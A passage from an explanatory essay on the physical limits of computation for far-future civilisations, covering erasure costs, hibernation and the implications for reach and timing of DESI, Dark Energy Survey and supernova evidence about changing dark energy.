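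The number of bits a civilisation can erase therefore depends heavily on its deadline. If it converted all the ordinary matter in a supercluster into energy over 10^33 years, before protons decayed, its computers would run at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues give a total of 10^80 erasures, but their figures for power and temperature imply about 10^90. With 6 × 10^44 years, the civilisation could run its computers at 10^-8 kelvin and erase 10^93 bits. To erase 10^115 bits, it would have to run them near 10^-30 kelvin and wait about 10^17 years after each erasure for them to cool. This calculation uses the ordinary formula for radiation, which is too optimistic at such long wavelengths.

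If protons instead last 10^37 years, the lifetime that Adams and Laughlin use, the civilisation could spend one solar mass of energy evenly over that time. With a radiator as large as the region bound to the Local Group, its computer would run at about 8 × 10^-10 kelvin. It would get 2 × 10^79 erasures, three or four billion times as many as at today's background temperature. That gain is more than 20 orders of magnitude smaller than the claimed factor. The sky will cool to the computer's temperature in about 380 billion years, and waiting longer would hardly increase the number of erasures.

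Self-heating also weakens Ord's comparison. By the t^(1/4) rule, a galaxy with 10^37 years to compute can do about three million times as much computation as an identical galaxy with an equal radiator that must finish within 150 billion years. A cluster of 1,000 galaxies with the longer time limit would then do only slightly more computation than two billion galaxies with the shorter one. If protons are stable, or the civilisation can build computers without them, the cluster regains its advantage.

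Matter also limits memory. In principle, the planets and other solid bodies of a supercluster could store about 10^75 bits at the horizon temperature, but each bit would have to be lighter than an electron. Sandberg and colleagues put the practical limit for bits made of atoms at around 10^69. Bits that heavy would almost never tunnel, so they would rarely need repair. Messages would take 326 million years to cross the civilisation. This would greatly slow any computation that had to synchronise the whole system before the next step, but would matter little if each region worked independently.

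### Staying safe during the sleep

A sleeping civilisation would lose little to starlight and the ejection of stars over a trillion years. The larger danger is that something destroys the civilisation or takes its resources before it wakes.

While the sky cools, the number of erasures per joule grows by a fraction H each year, where H is the expansion rate. Waiting raises the expected total only if the annual risk of losing everything is smaller than H, or about one in 17.5 billion. A civilisation with an annual risk of one in a billion should therefore start immediately. The same threshold applies to pure time preference, so discounting later benefits by more than H per year would also rule out waiting. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a dormant civilisation could count time as it experiences it, so the wait would seem like an instant, but this doesn't reduce the risk of losing everything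 in the meantime.

Backup copies could reduce the risk from equipment failure. If each copy has an independent chance p of failing in a given period, the chance that all n fail together is pⁿ. Even if the civilisation adds copies very slowly, with n growing in proportion to the logarithm of time, this chance can fall quickly enough to keep the combined risk over endless time below 100%. Copies would not protect against a danger that destroyed all of them at once.

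Rivals are harder to plan for. Sandberg and colleagues propose leaving automatic systems to watch the territory, stop invaders and prevent younger civilisations from launching self-copying probes. Defenders can stockpile supplies at home, whereas attackers must carry theirs across space. A sleeping civilisation could also threaten to destroy its resources if invaded, so an attacker who wanted only those resources would gain nothing. Hanson argues that guards would have to stay substantially active to detect and respond to attacks.

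A civilisation with a galaxy's worth of matter could easily spare the energy to guard its sleepers. Converting one per cent of a solar mass into energy could supply the guards with about 5 × 10^25 watts, an eighth of the Sun's output, for 1.2 trillion years. But using that much power produces waste heat, which makes the sleepers easier to find.

Other precautions would be visible. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the hypothesis, concedes that sleepers should still have machines collecting intergalactic gas and keeping stars from drifting out of galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for places where such losses are unusually low, or for bound structures heavier than cosmology predicts. They infer from the apparent absence of large engineering projects that any nearby sleepers either care little about extra resources outside their own region or don't mind losing contact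 between their settlements.

### Limits on all computation

Some limits apply whether a civilisation waits or not. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates how much all the matter we could have observed might have computed since the Big Bang. He uses the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which says that a system with energy E can perform at most

2E/(πħ)

elementary operations per second. For one kilogram converted fully into computing energy, that is 5 × 10^50. Multiplying the energy within the observable region by the age of the universe gives a total proportional to ρc⁵t⁴/ħ, where ρ is the density of matter and t is the age. The result is about 10^120 operations.

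These operations include every change from one distinct state to another, and they need not erase anything. By comparison, Lloyd estimates that all the computers built by 2001 had performed no more than about 10^31 operations. Lloyd also estimates that matter and energy could hold about 10^90 bits if every particle stored as much information as possible. Gravity might raise this to 10^120, though physicists need a quantum theory of gravity to be sure. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* gives an upper limit of 10^122 bits on the information stored within our causal region.

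Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* estimates how much computing a civilisation could do in the future. It imagines self-copying machines that spread at nearly the speed of light, convert matter into radiation and beam it back to one place. Only an eighth of the volume within the horizon is close enough for this to work, and expansion weakens the returning beams by another factor of eight on average. The civilisation therefore receives 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing this by kT ln 2 at the horizon temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed.

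| Source | What it counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | Operations by all observable matter since the Big Bang | 10^120 |
| Lloyd | Bits in storage at one time, without gravity | 10^90 |
| Krauss and Starkman | Bits that one place can process in the entire future | 1.35 × 10^120 |
| Krauss and Starkman | Bits processed by scattered computers that report to one place | about a sixth of that |

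Lloyd's limit on operations and the limit for one place are similar because both grow as the square of the ratio of a cosmic time to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. For the cosmic time, Lloyd uses the present age of the universe, and Krauss and Starkman use 1/H, which happens to be almost the same today.

Krauss and Starkman's result for scattered computers also favours computing in one place, as Ord does, but by a much smaller margin. They limit those computers only by the speed at which matter can change state, and leave out the energy needed to erase bits in a warm universe. Including that energy would have made the scattered computers do far worse.

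The objection from Bennett and colleagues does not overturn the limit for one place. Krauss and Starkman get the same number from the maximum entropy that the collected energy could have at the horizon temperature, so their limit already allows for entropy stored locally. They also conclude that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power would double 400 times in 600 years, increasing by a factor of 2^400, or about 10^120.

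A reversible computer could exceed this number of operations because it need not erase a bit at every step. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, one solar mass running at the maximum speed for 10^37 years could perform about 3 × 10^125 operations. To run that long, it would need an error rate below one in 10^25 operations, even if it used its whole mass to correct errors at the horizon temperature.

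## If dark energy is not constant

Nearly all the limits described so far assume that dark energy has a constant density. If the density changes, light leaving today could reach more of the universe or less, and the time available could be endless or fairly short. Physicists can calculate what each kind of change would do, but it is harder to find out which kind, if any, is happening, because measurements cover only the past.

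### How w sets the reach

The equation of state, w, determines how quickly dark energy thins out. Suppose that a volume V of space contains dark energy with density ρ and pressure p = wρ. When the volume grows by dV, the energy inside changes by −p dV, just as a gas loses energy by pushing a piston. For a constant w, it follows that

ρ ∝ a^(−3(1+w)).

Matter has almost no pressure, so its w is effectively 0 and its density falls as 1/a³. Dark energy with w = −1 has a constant density, as in the standard model. If w is between −1 and 0, dark energy thins out more slowly than matter as space expands, and if w is below −1, it becomes denser.

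Once dark energy dominates, H is proportional to the square root of its density. The comoving distance that light can still cover, ∫ c dt/a, equals ∫ c da/(a²H), so each step of the sum is proportional to

a^(−2 + 3(1+w)/2) da.

The sum converges only if this exponent is below −1, which requires w < −1/3. The expansion accelerates under the same condition.

For w between −1 and −1/3, the scale factor grows as a power of time (about 6.7 for w = −0.9) instead of exponentially. The reachable distance is still finite, but larger than the standard model's 16.5 billion light years. For w above −1/3, light eventually reaches everywhere. A constant w that high would contradict the observed acceleration, but w could rise above −1/3 later, and galaxies that now seem out of reach would then become reachable.

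### The Big Rip

If w stays below −1, the growing density makes expansion faster and faster until the scale factor becomes infinite after a finite time. Robert Caldwell, Marc Kamionkowski and Nevin Weinberg described this ending, the Big Rip, in 2003. The time left is ∫ da/(aH), from a = 1 to infinity. Leaving out matter, and using Ord's values for the Hubble constant and the share of dark energy, it is

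2/(3|1+w| × H₀√0.692) = 11.5/|1+w| billion years.

This gives 115 billion years for w = −1.1 and 23 billion for w = −1.5. Including matter shortens these times to 114 and 22.5 billion years.

Gravitationally bound objects would not survive either. The outward push on an orbiting body is proportional to H², which grows without limit, so it eventually overcomes any gravitational pull. Setting the two equal shows that an orbit of period P comes apart when the time left is

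P√(2|1+3w|)/(6π|1+w|).

A system with orbital period P would become unbound 1.14P before the Big Rip if w = −1.1, and 0.28P before it if w = −1.5. The Sun circles the Milky Way in about 230 million years, so it would break away from the galaxy some 260 million years before the Big Rip in the first case and 65 million years before it in the second. Earth would leave the Sun 14 months before the Big Rip in the first case and three and a half months before it in the second. Planets, machines and finally atoms would then break apart.

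### Dark energy that turns negative

Dark energy may be a mixture of a field whose energy declines and a negative cosmological constant, which pulls space together. At first, the field's positive energy would outweigh the negative constant. As the field and matter thinned out, the total density would fall to zero and expansion would stop. Space would then contract until everything collapsed in a Big Crunch.

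*The Fate of the Accelerating Universe* points out that a negative cosmological constant, however small, always stops the expansion eventually, unless some dark energy has w below −1. Its numerical example starts with a negative constant only 2% as large as the energy of the field, too small for any present telescope to detect. If the field kept w = −0.9, this constant would take about 1.2 trillion years to stop the expansion.

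The collapse could also come much sooner. According to *Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe*, many models put it about as far in the future as the Big Bang is in the past. In these models the field's mass, which sets how quickly it changes, is comparable to the present expansion rate. A much heavier field would have changed long ago, and a much lighter one would look constant today. If the field is only now starting to change, most of its change therefore happens within the next ten or twenty billion years.

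### DESI and the three supernova samples

Cosmologists trace the history of expansion by measuring distances at many redshifts. One method uses baryon acoustic oscillations, sound waves in the hot early universe that left a slight excess of pairs of galaxies at one particular separation, now nearly 500 million light years. Because this separation is known, its apparent size shows how far away the galaxies are. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, has measured the pattern more precisely than any earlier survey.

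*DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports 13 distance measurements from DESI's second data release, at redshifts from about 0.3 to 2.3. On their own, they fit constant dark energy well. Their χ², which measures the mismatch with the model, is 10.2, and chance errors alone should produce about 11.

The hint of change appears when DESI's distances are combined with other data. Researchers usually fit the formula

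w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where w₀ is today's value and wₐ measures the change. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. With the microwave background added, DESI's data favour a changing w at 3.1σ, as *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) recounts. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a result this strong about once in 500 trials.

Researchers also added data on type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly equal intrinsic brightness whose faintness reveals their distance. The strength of the preference for changing dark energy then depended on which supernova collection they used: 2.8σ with Pantheon+, 3.8σ with Union3 and 4.2σ with the Dark Energy Survey's five-year sample.

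Corrections described in *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed much of that disagreement. A new calibration of the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae and an exact formula for dust lowered the survey's combined result from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. Better estimates of the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies raised the Pantheon+ result to 3.2σ and lowered the Union3 result to 3.4σ. The recalibration changed the Dark Energy Survey's supernova-only result by less than 0.2σ, which shows that small errors in one kind of data can have large effects on the combined result.

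*SPT-3G D1*, which uses a different set of microwave data, finds a weaker preference for dark energy that changes over time. With two of the three supernova samples, that preference is now below 3σ.

Camilleri and colleagues merged Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's sample to get 2,884 supernovae. Combined with the microwave background and two sets of galaxy distances, these favour a changing w at 3.3σ. But a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for having extra adjustable numbers, gives odds of only about three to two in favour of change. The result also depends on nearby supernovae. Removing those with redshifts below 0.1, about a quarter of the sample, shifts the matter density estimated from the supernovae by about 2σ.

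If w is assumed to be constant, the same data give −1.002 ± 0.017. This agrees with the standard model's value of −1, but it does not settle whether dark energy is constant, because it is a compromise between data sets that disagree. The supernovae and galaxy distances favour a w above −1, while the microwave background favours a lower value. A slight curvature of space could also reconcile them. It is preferred at 2.6σ, though the Bayesian comparison weakly disfavours it.

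### The Dark Energy Survey and other tests

The Dark Energy Survey photographed an eighth of the sky between 2013 and 2019. In January 2026 it released an analysis of six years of data on how galaxies cluster and how gravity distorts their images. Ofer Lahav, quoted in STFC's *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe*, said that the main results supported constant dark energy and that later work would test whether it changes over time.

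Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, carried out such a test. They combined the survey's clustering, lensing, supernovae and acoustic oscillations, and found a 2.2σ departure from constant dark energy. Adding DESI and the microwave background raised this to 3.0σ. When they left out one kind of data at a time, the departure ranged from 2.3σ to 3.2σ, always with w above −1 today and lower in the past. Without any supernovae it was 2.6σ, so errors in supernova brightness cannot account for all of it.

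On 16 November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* reported that the survey's final results "don't quite fit the leading theory of cosmology". That description is consistent with a deviation of two or three σ, below the five that particle physicists usually require before claiming a discovery.

Mukherjee and More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, combined distortions of galaxy images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii with DESI's distances, the recalibrated supernovae and the abundances of light elements, but left out the microwave background. They found a 2.4σ preference for dark energy that changes over time, and concluded that most of this preference comes from the distance measurements.

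The table also includes fits with each recalibrated supernova sample from *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026).

| Data | w₀ | wₐ | Preference for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI, microwave background, Pantheon+ | −0.81 | −0.68 | 3.2σ |
| DESI, microwave background, Union3.1 | −0.72 | −0.95 | 3.3σ |
| DESI, microwave background, Dark Energy Survey supernovae | −0.80 | −0.72 | 3.2σ |
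| DESI and Dark Energy Survey distances, microwave background, merged supernovae | −0.86 | −0.60 | 3.3σ |
| Dark Energy Survey alone, four methods | −0.84 | −0.44 | 2.2σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI, microwave background | −0.82 | −0.63 | 3.0σ |
| Subaru lensing, DESI, Dark Energy Survey supernovae | −0.83 | −1.23 | 2.4σ |

The rows share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be. Six of the seven use DESI's second release, and at least six use some of the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae, because Pantheon+ also includes some of them. An error in either dataset would affect several rows in the same direction.

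The European space telescope Euclid may provide a more independent test. On 12 November 2026 the European Space Agency published Euclid's first large data set, which covers more than 900 million galaxies observed over 13 months. Qubit's *Egymilliárd galaxis megfigyelésével indított az európai űrtávcső* (2026) describes the release as material for future studies of dark energy. The telescope should have mapped over a third of the sky by 2031.

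### Could the ages of stars mimic acceleration?

In November 2025 a group at Yonsei University in South Korea made the more radical claim that the universe's expansion is no longer accelerating. Astronomers correct a supernova's brightness for its colour and how quickly it fades. The group argued that even after these corrections, supernovae from younger stars are fainter than those from older stars. Distant galaxies appear as they were long ago, when their stars were younger. Their supernovae would therefore look too faint, so astronomers would place them too far away and overestimate the acceleration.

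*Pantheon+ supernovae corrected for progenitor age indicate the universe is decelerating* (2026) corrects supernova brightness by 0.030 magnitudes per billion years of progenitor age. It cites a study of 300 galaxies that found a correlation of up to 5.5σ between the galaxies' ages and the leftover differences in supernova brightness. At a redshift of 0.5, a supernova in the standard model is only about 0.12 magnitudes fainter than it would be if expansion neither sped up nor slowed down. At this rate of correction, an average age difference of four billion years would account for all of that dimming.

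Phil Wiseman and colleagues at the University of Southampton led the rebuttal, *Still Accelerating* (2026). They mainly objected that the claim left out a standard correction for the mass of the host galaxy. Massive galaxies tend to have older stars, so this correction also removes much of any effect of age. After applying it, Wiseman's team found no remaining correlation with age. They also argued that the claim overstated the age difference between the stars behind nearby and distant supernovae, because it used the wrong distribution of times between a star's birth and its explosion.

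*Still non-accelerating* (2026) replies that the age effect persists under different assumptions about how a galaxy's age relates to the age of the star that exploded. The June 2026 paper on Pantheon+ concludes that expansion is already slowing.

Camilleri and colleagues included a model of supernova ages among their tests for error. Including it changed their measure of the acceleration at a redshift of 0.2, about 2.5 billion years ago, by 0.001, compared with a total uncertainty of 0.021. This shows that correcting for age need not remove the acceleration, but it does not settle the dispute independently because the model comes from Wiseman's earlier work. The claim of a slowdown requires both a large effect per billion years and a large age difference, and the rebuttal gives specific reasons to doubt each. Acceleration today remains the better-supported conclusion, though whether dark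 energy is weakening is still open.

### Why the usual formula cannot predict the future

The formula w₀ + wₐ(1 − a) is linear in a. Abbott and colleagues present it as a description of dark energy at low redshifts, and their data constrain w best at redshifts between about 0.05 and 0.5. Errors in wₐ can change w much more in the future than in the past, because past values of a lie between 0 and 1 while future values have no upper limit. An error of 0.18 in wₐ, about the present uncertainty, changes w by 0.09 at a = 0.5 but by 1.6 at a = 10.

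With the values that Camilleri and colleagues found, the line is

w = −1.461 + 0.60a.

Dark energy would have been densest about 3.5 billion years ago and would have lost some 5% of its density since. If w kept following this linear trend, acceleration would end about ten billion years from now, when distances had grown to 1.8 times their present size. By the time they had grown to 4.1 times (a = 4.1), w would exceed 1, which is possible for an ordinary field only if its potential energy is negative. As w continued to rise, dark energy would practically vanish, and there would be no event horizon. Light leaving Earth today would travel past the 16.5 billion light year limit set by constant dark energy after about 33 billion years, and would keep going.

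The same past is compatible with other futures, and no measurement of it can exclude them without a theory of what dark energy is. If w stayed at today's value of −0.861, light could cover about 21 billion light years. If dark energy kept its present density from now on, the limit would be 16.5 billion light years again. If its density kept falling and became negative, the universe would collapse.

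The straight-line fit is hard to explain even as a description of the past, because it has w crossing −1. Abbott and colleagues note that the simplest models, with a single ordinary field, cannot produce such a crossing. A real crossing would require something stranger, such as a force between dark energy and dark matter or a change in the law of gravity. The apparent crossing could also be an artefact of fitting a straight line to a w that changed in some other way.

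### A crunch after 33 billion years

*The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) replaces the line with a physical model in which dark energy combines a negative cosmological constant with an axion, a hypothetical, extremely light particle. In this model, the rapid expansion of the early universe held the axion's field in place, and the field is now beginning to roll towards lower energy.

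Luu, Qiu and Tye's best fit divides today's total density into 0.28 for matter, 2.33 for the axion and −1.61 for the cosmological constant. These shares add up to 1, as they must in a flat universe. The axion and the constant together contribute 0.72, which astronomers observe as dark energy. When the axion loses its energy, the negative constant dominates and the universe eventually collapses. They calculate a lifespan of 33.3 billion years for the universe.

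A rough calculation confirms that the 33 billion years are counted from the Big Bang. It uses the paper's densities and axion mass, the usual wave-shaped energy curve for axions, and a present w of −0.75, close to the value the model was meant to explain. When the field and the expansion rate are followed forwards in small steps, expansion stops about 13 billion years from now, when distances are 1.8 times as large as today. The crunch comes about seven billion years later, which is 20 billion years from now and 34 billion after the Big Bang. For the crunch to be 33 billion years from today, the present w would have to be about −0.97, and the model would no longer explain the change in w that motivated it.

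By Luu, Qiu and Tye's figures, the universe has about 19.5 billion years left. The prediction is precise only within their model, and they stress that it depends on both the axion and the recent evidence that w is above −1. In their model, w can never fall below −1, so the model cannot reproduce the crossing of −1 in the straight-line fits. The best fit may also have moved, because the original data included the supernovae whose recalibration later weakened the case that dark energy changes.

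### Reach and the cost of delay

For constant w, the integral used for the affectable universe needs only one change:

r = 14.4 × ∫₀¹ dx / √(0.692x^(3(1+w)) + 0.308x³).

As in the standard model, a year's delay costs a fraction 3/r of the reachable galaxies, with r in light years.

| Future | Range of light leaving today, billion light years | Galaxies lost per year of delay | Time left, billion years |
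|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy fades away | unlimited | none | no end |
| w = −0.8 | 23.7 | one in 7.9 billion | no end |
| w = −0.9 | 19.4 | one in 6.5 billion | no end |
| w = −1 | 16.5 | one in 5.5 billion | no end |
| w = −1.1 | 14.3 | one in 4.8 billion | 114 |
| w = −1.5 | 9.4 | one in 3.1 billion | 22 |
| Axion crunch | about 15 | one in 5 billion | about 20 |

The number of reachable galaxies varies more than the radius. It is three times the standard figure at w = −0.8 and less than a fifth of it at w = −1.5. But the loss from a year's delay stays within a factor of three in every row where delay causes a loss. Ord's case for putting safety before speed therefore holds under all these changes to dark energy. Even at w = −1.5, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 30 million years.

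If the universe ends, settlers who arrive late have little time to use what they reach. Settlers who wanted at least five billion years at their destination before the axion crunch could travel only about 11 billion light years, even at nearly the speed of light. In a Big Rip, the same requirement would barely reduce their range. At w = −1.5, light covers 97% of its total range by five billion years before the end, because expansion prevents it from getting much further after that.

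The Local Group would also become isolated at a different time, after about 70 billion years if w were −1.1 or 370 billion if it were −0.9, compared with roughly 150 billion in the standard model. In a universe that collapses, separated galaxies would come back together, but civilisations would have little time to make use of the renewed contact.

### Hibernation and waiting

Freese and Kinney pointed out that a constant w slightly above −1 would allow the endless cooling that Dyson's plan needs. If dark energy faded, the sky's temperature would fall as t^(−2/3), which is also fast enough for his schedule. The objections about failing clocks and finite memory would still apply.

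If the universe ends in a rip or a crunch, no schedule can give infinite experience, and sleeping may gain nothing. Dyson's store of 6 × 10^30 joules would keep a society as complex as humanity going at its present pace for more than 40 billion years. If the universe ended in about 20 billion years, such a society would have more than half its fuel left, so it would do better to live faster or support more people. At w = −1.1, it would have 114 billion years and could benefit from slowing down somewhat. On Dyson's scaling rule, the most experience a fixed store of energy can provide by a deadline grows as the square root of the time available, so spreading the energy over the whole period would give perhaps 50% more experience.

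Waiting for a colder sky before computing is more sensitive to the future of dark energy. Suppose a civilisation converts one solar mass into energy to erase bits, and sheds the heat through a radiator 50,000 light years in radius, about the size of the Milky Way. It should start roughly when the sky has cooled to the temperature that its waste heat would maintain in the radiator. If protons last 10^37 years, their decay sets the deadline in the universes that do not end.

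| Future | Best time to start, years from now | Gain in erasures over today |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy fades away | 10^23 | 350 million times |
| w = −0.9 | 2.1 trillion | 350 million times |
| w = −1 | 340 billion | 350 million times |
| w = −1.1 | 56 billion | about 90 times |
| w = −1.5 | 21 billion | about 35 times |
| Axion crunch | 13 billion | 1.8 times |

The gain is the same in the first three rows because waste heat sets the lowest useful temperature, however cold the sky gets. Weaker dark energy only makes the wait longer, which gives disasters and rivals more time to interfere. If the universe ends in a crunch, the sky never gets colder than about 1.5 kelvin. A civilisation that expected a trillion years of cooling and slept through the change from expansion to contraction would lose everything it had saved.

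A civilisation need not decide in advance which kind of universe it lives in. If it kept measuring the expansion while it waited, it would see an axion crunch coming, because expansion would slow to a stop seven billion years before the crunch. It could estimate the time left before a rip from w. If w is constant, that time is 11.5/|1+w| billion years, so a value above −1.034 would guarantee the 340 billion years that the standard plan requires. The constant-w fit by Camilleri and colleagues is almost two standard deviations above that threshold, but this is reassuring only if w is constant, and their own data give reason to doubt that.
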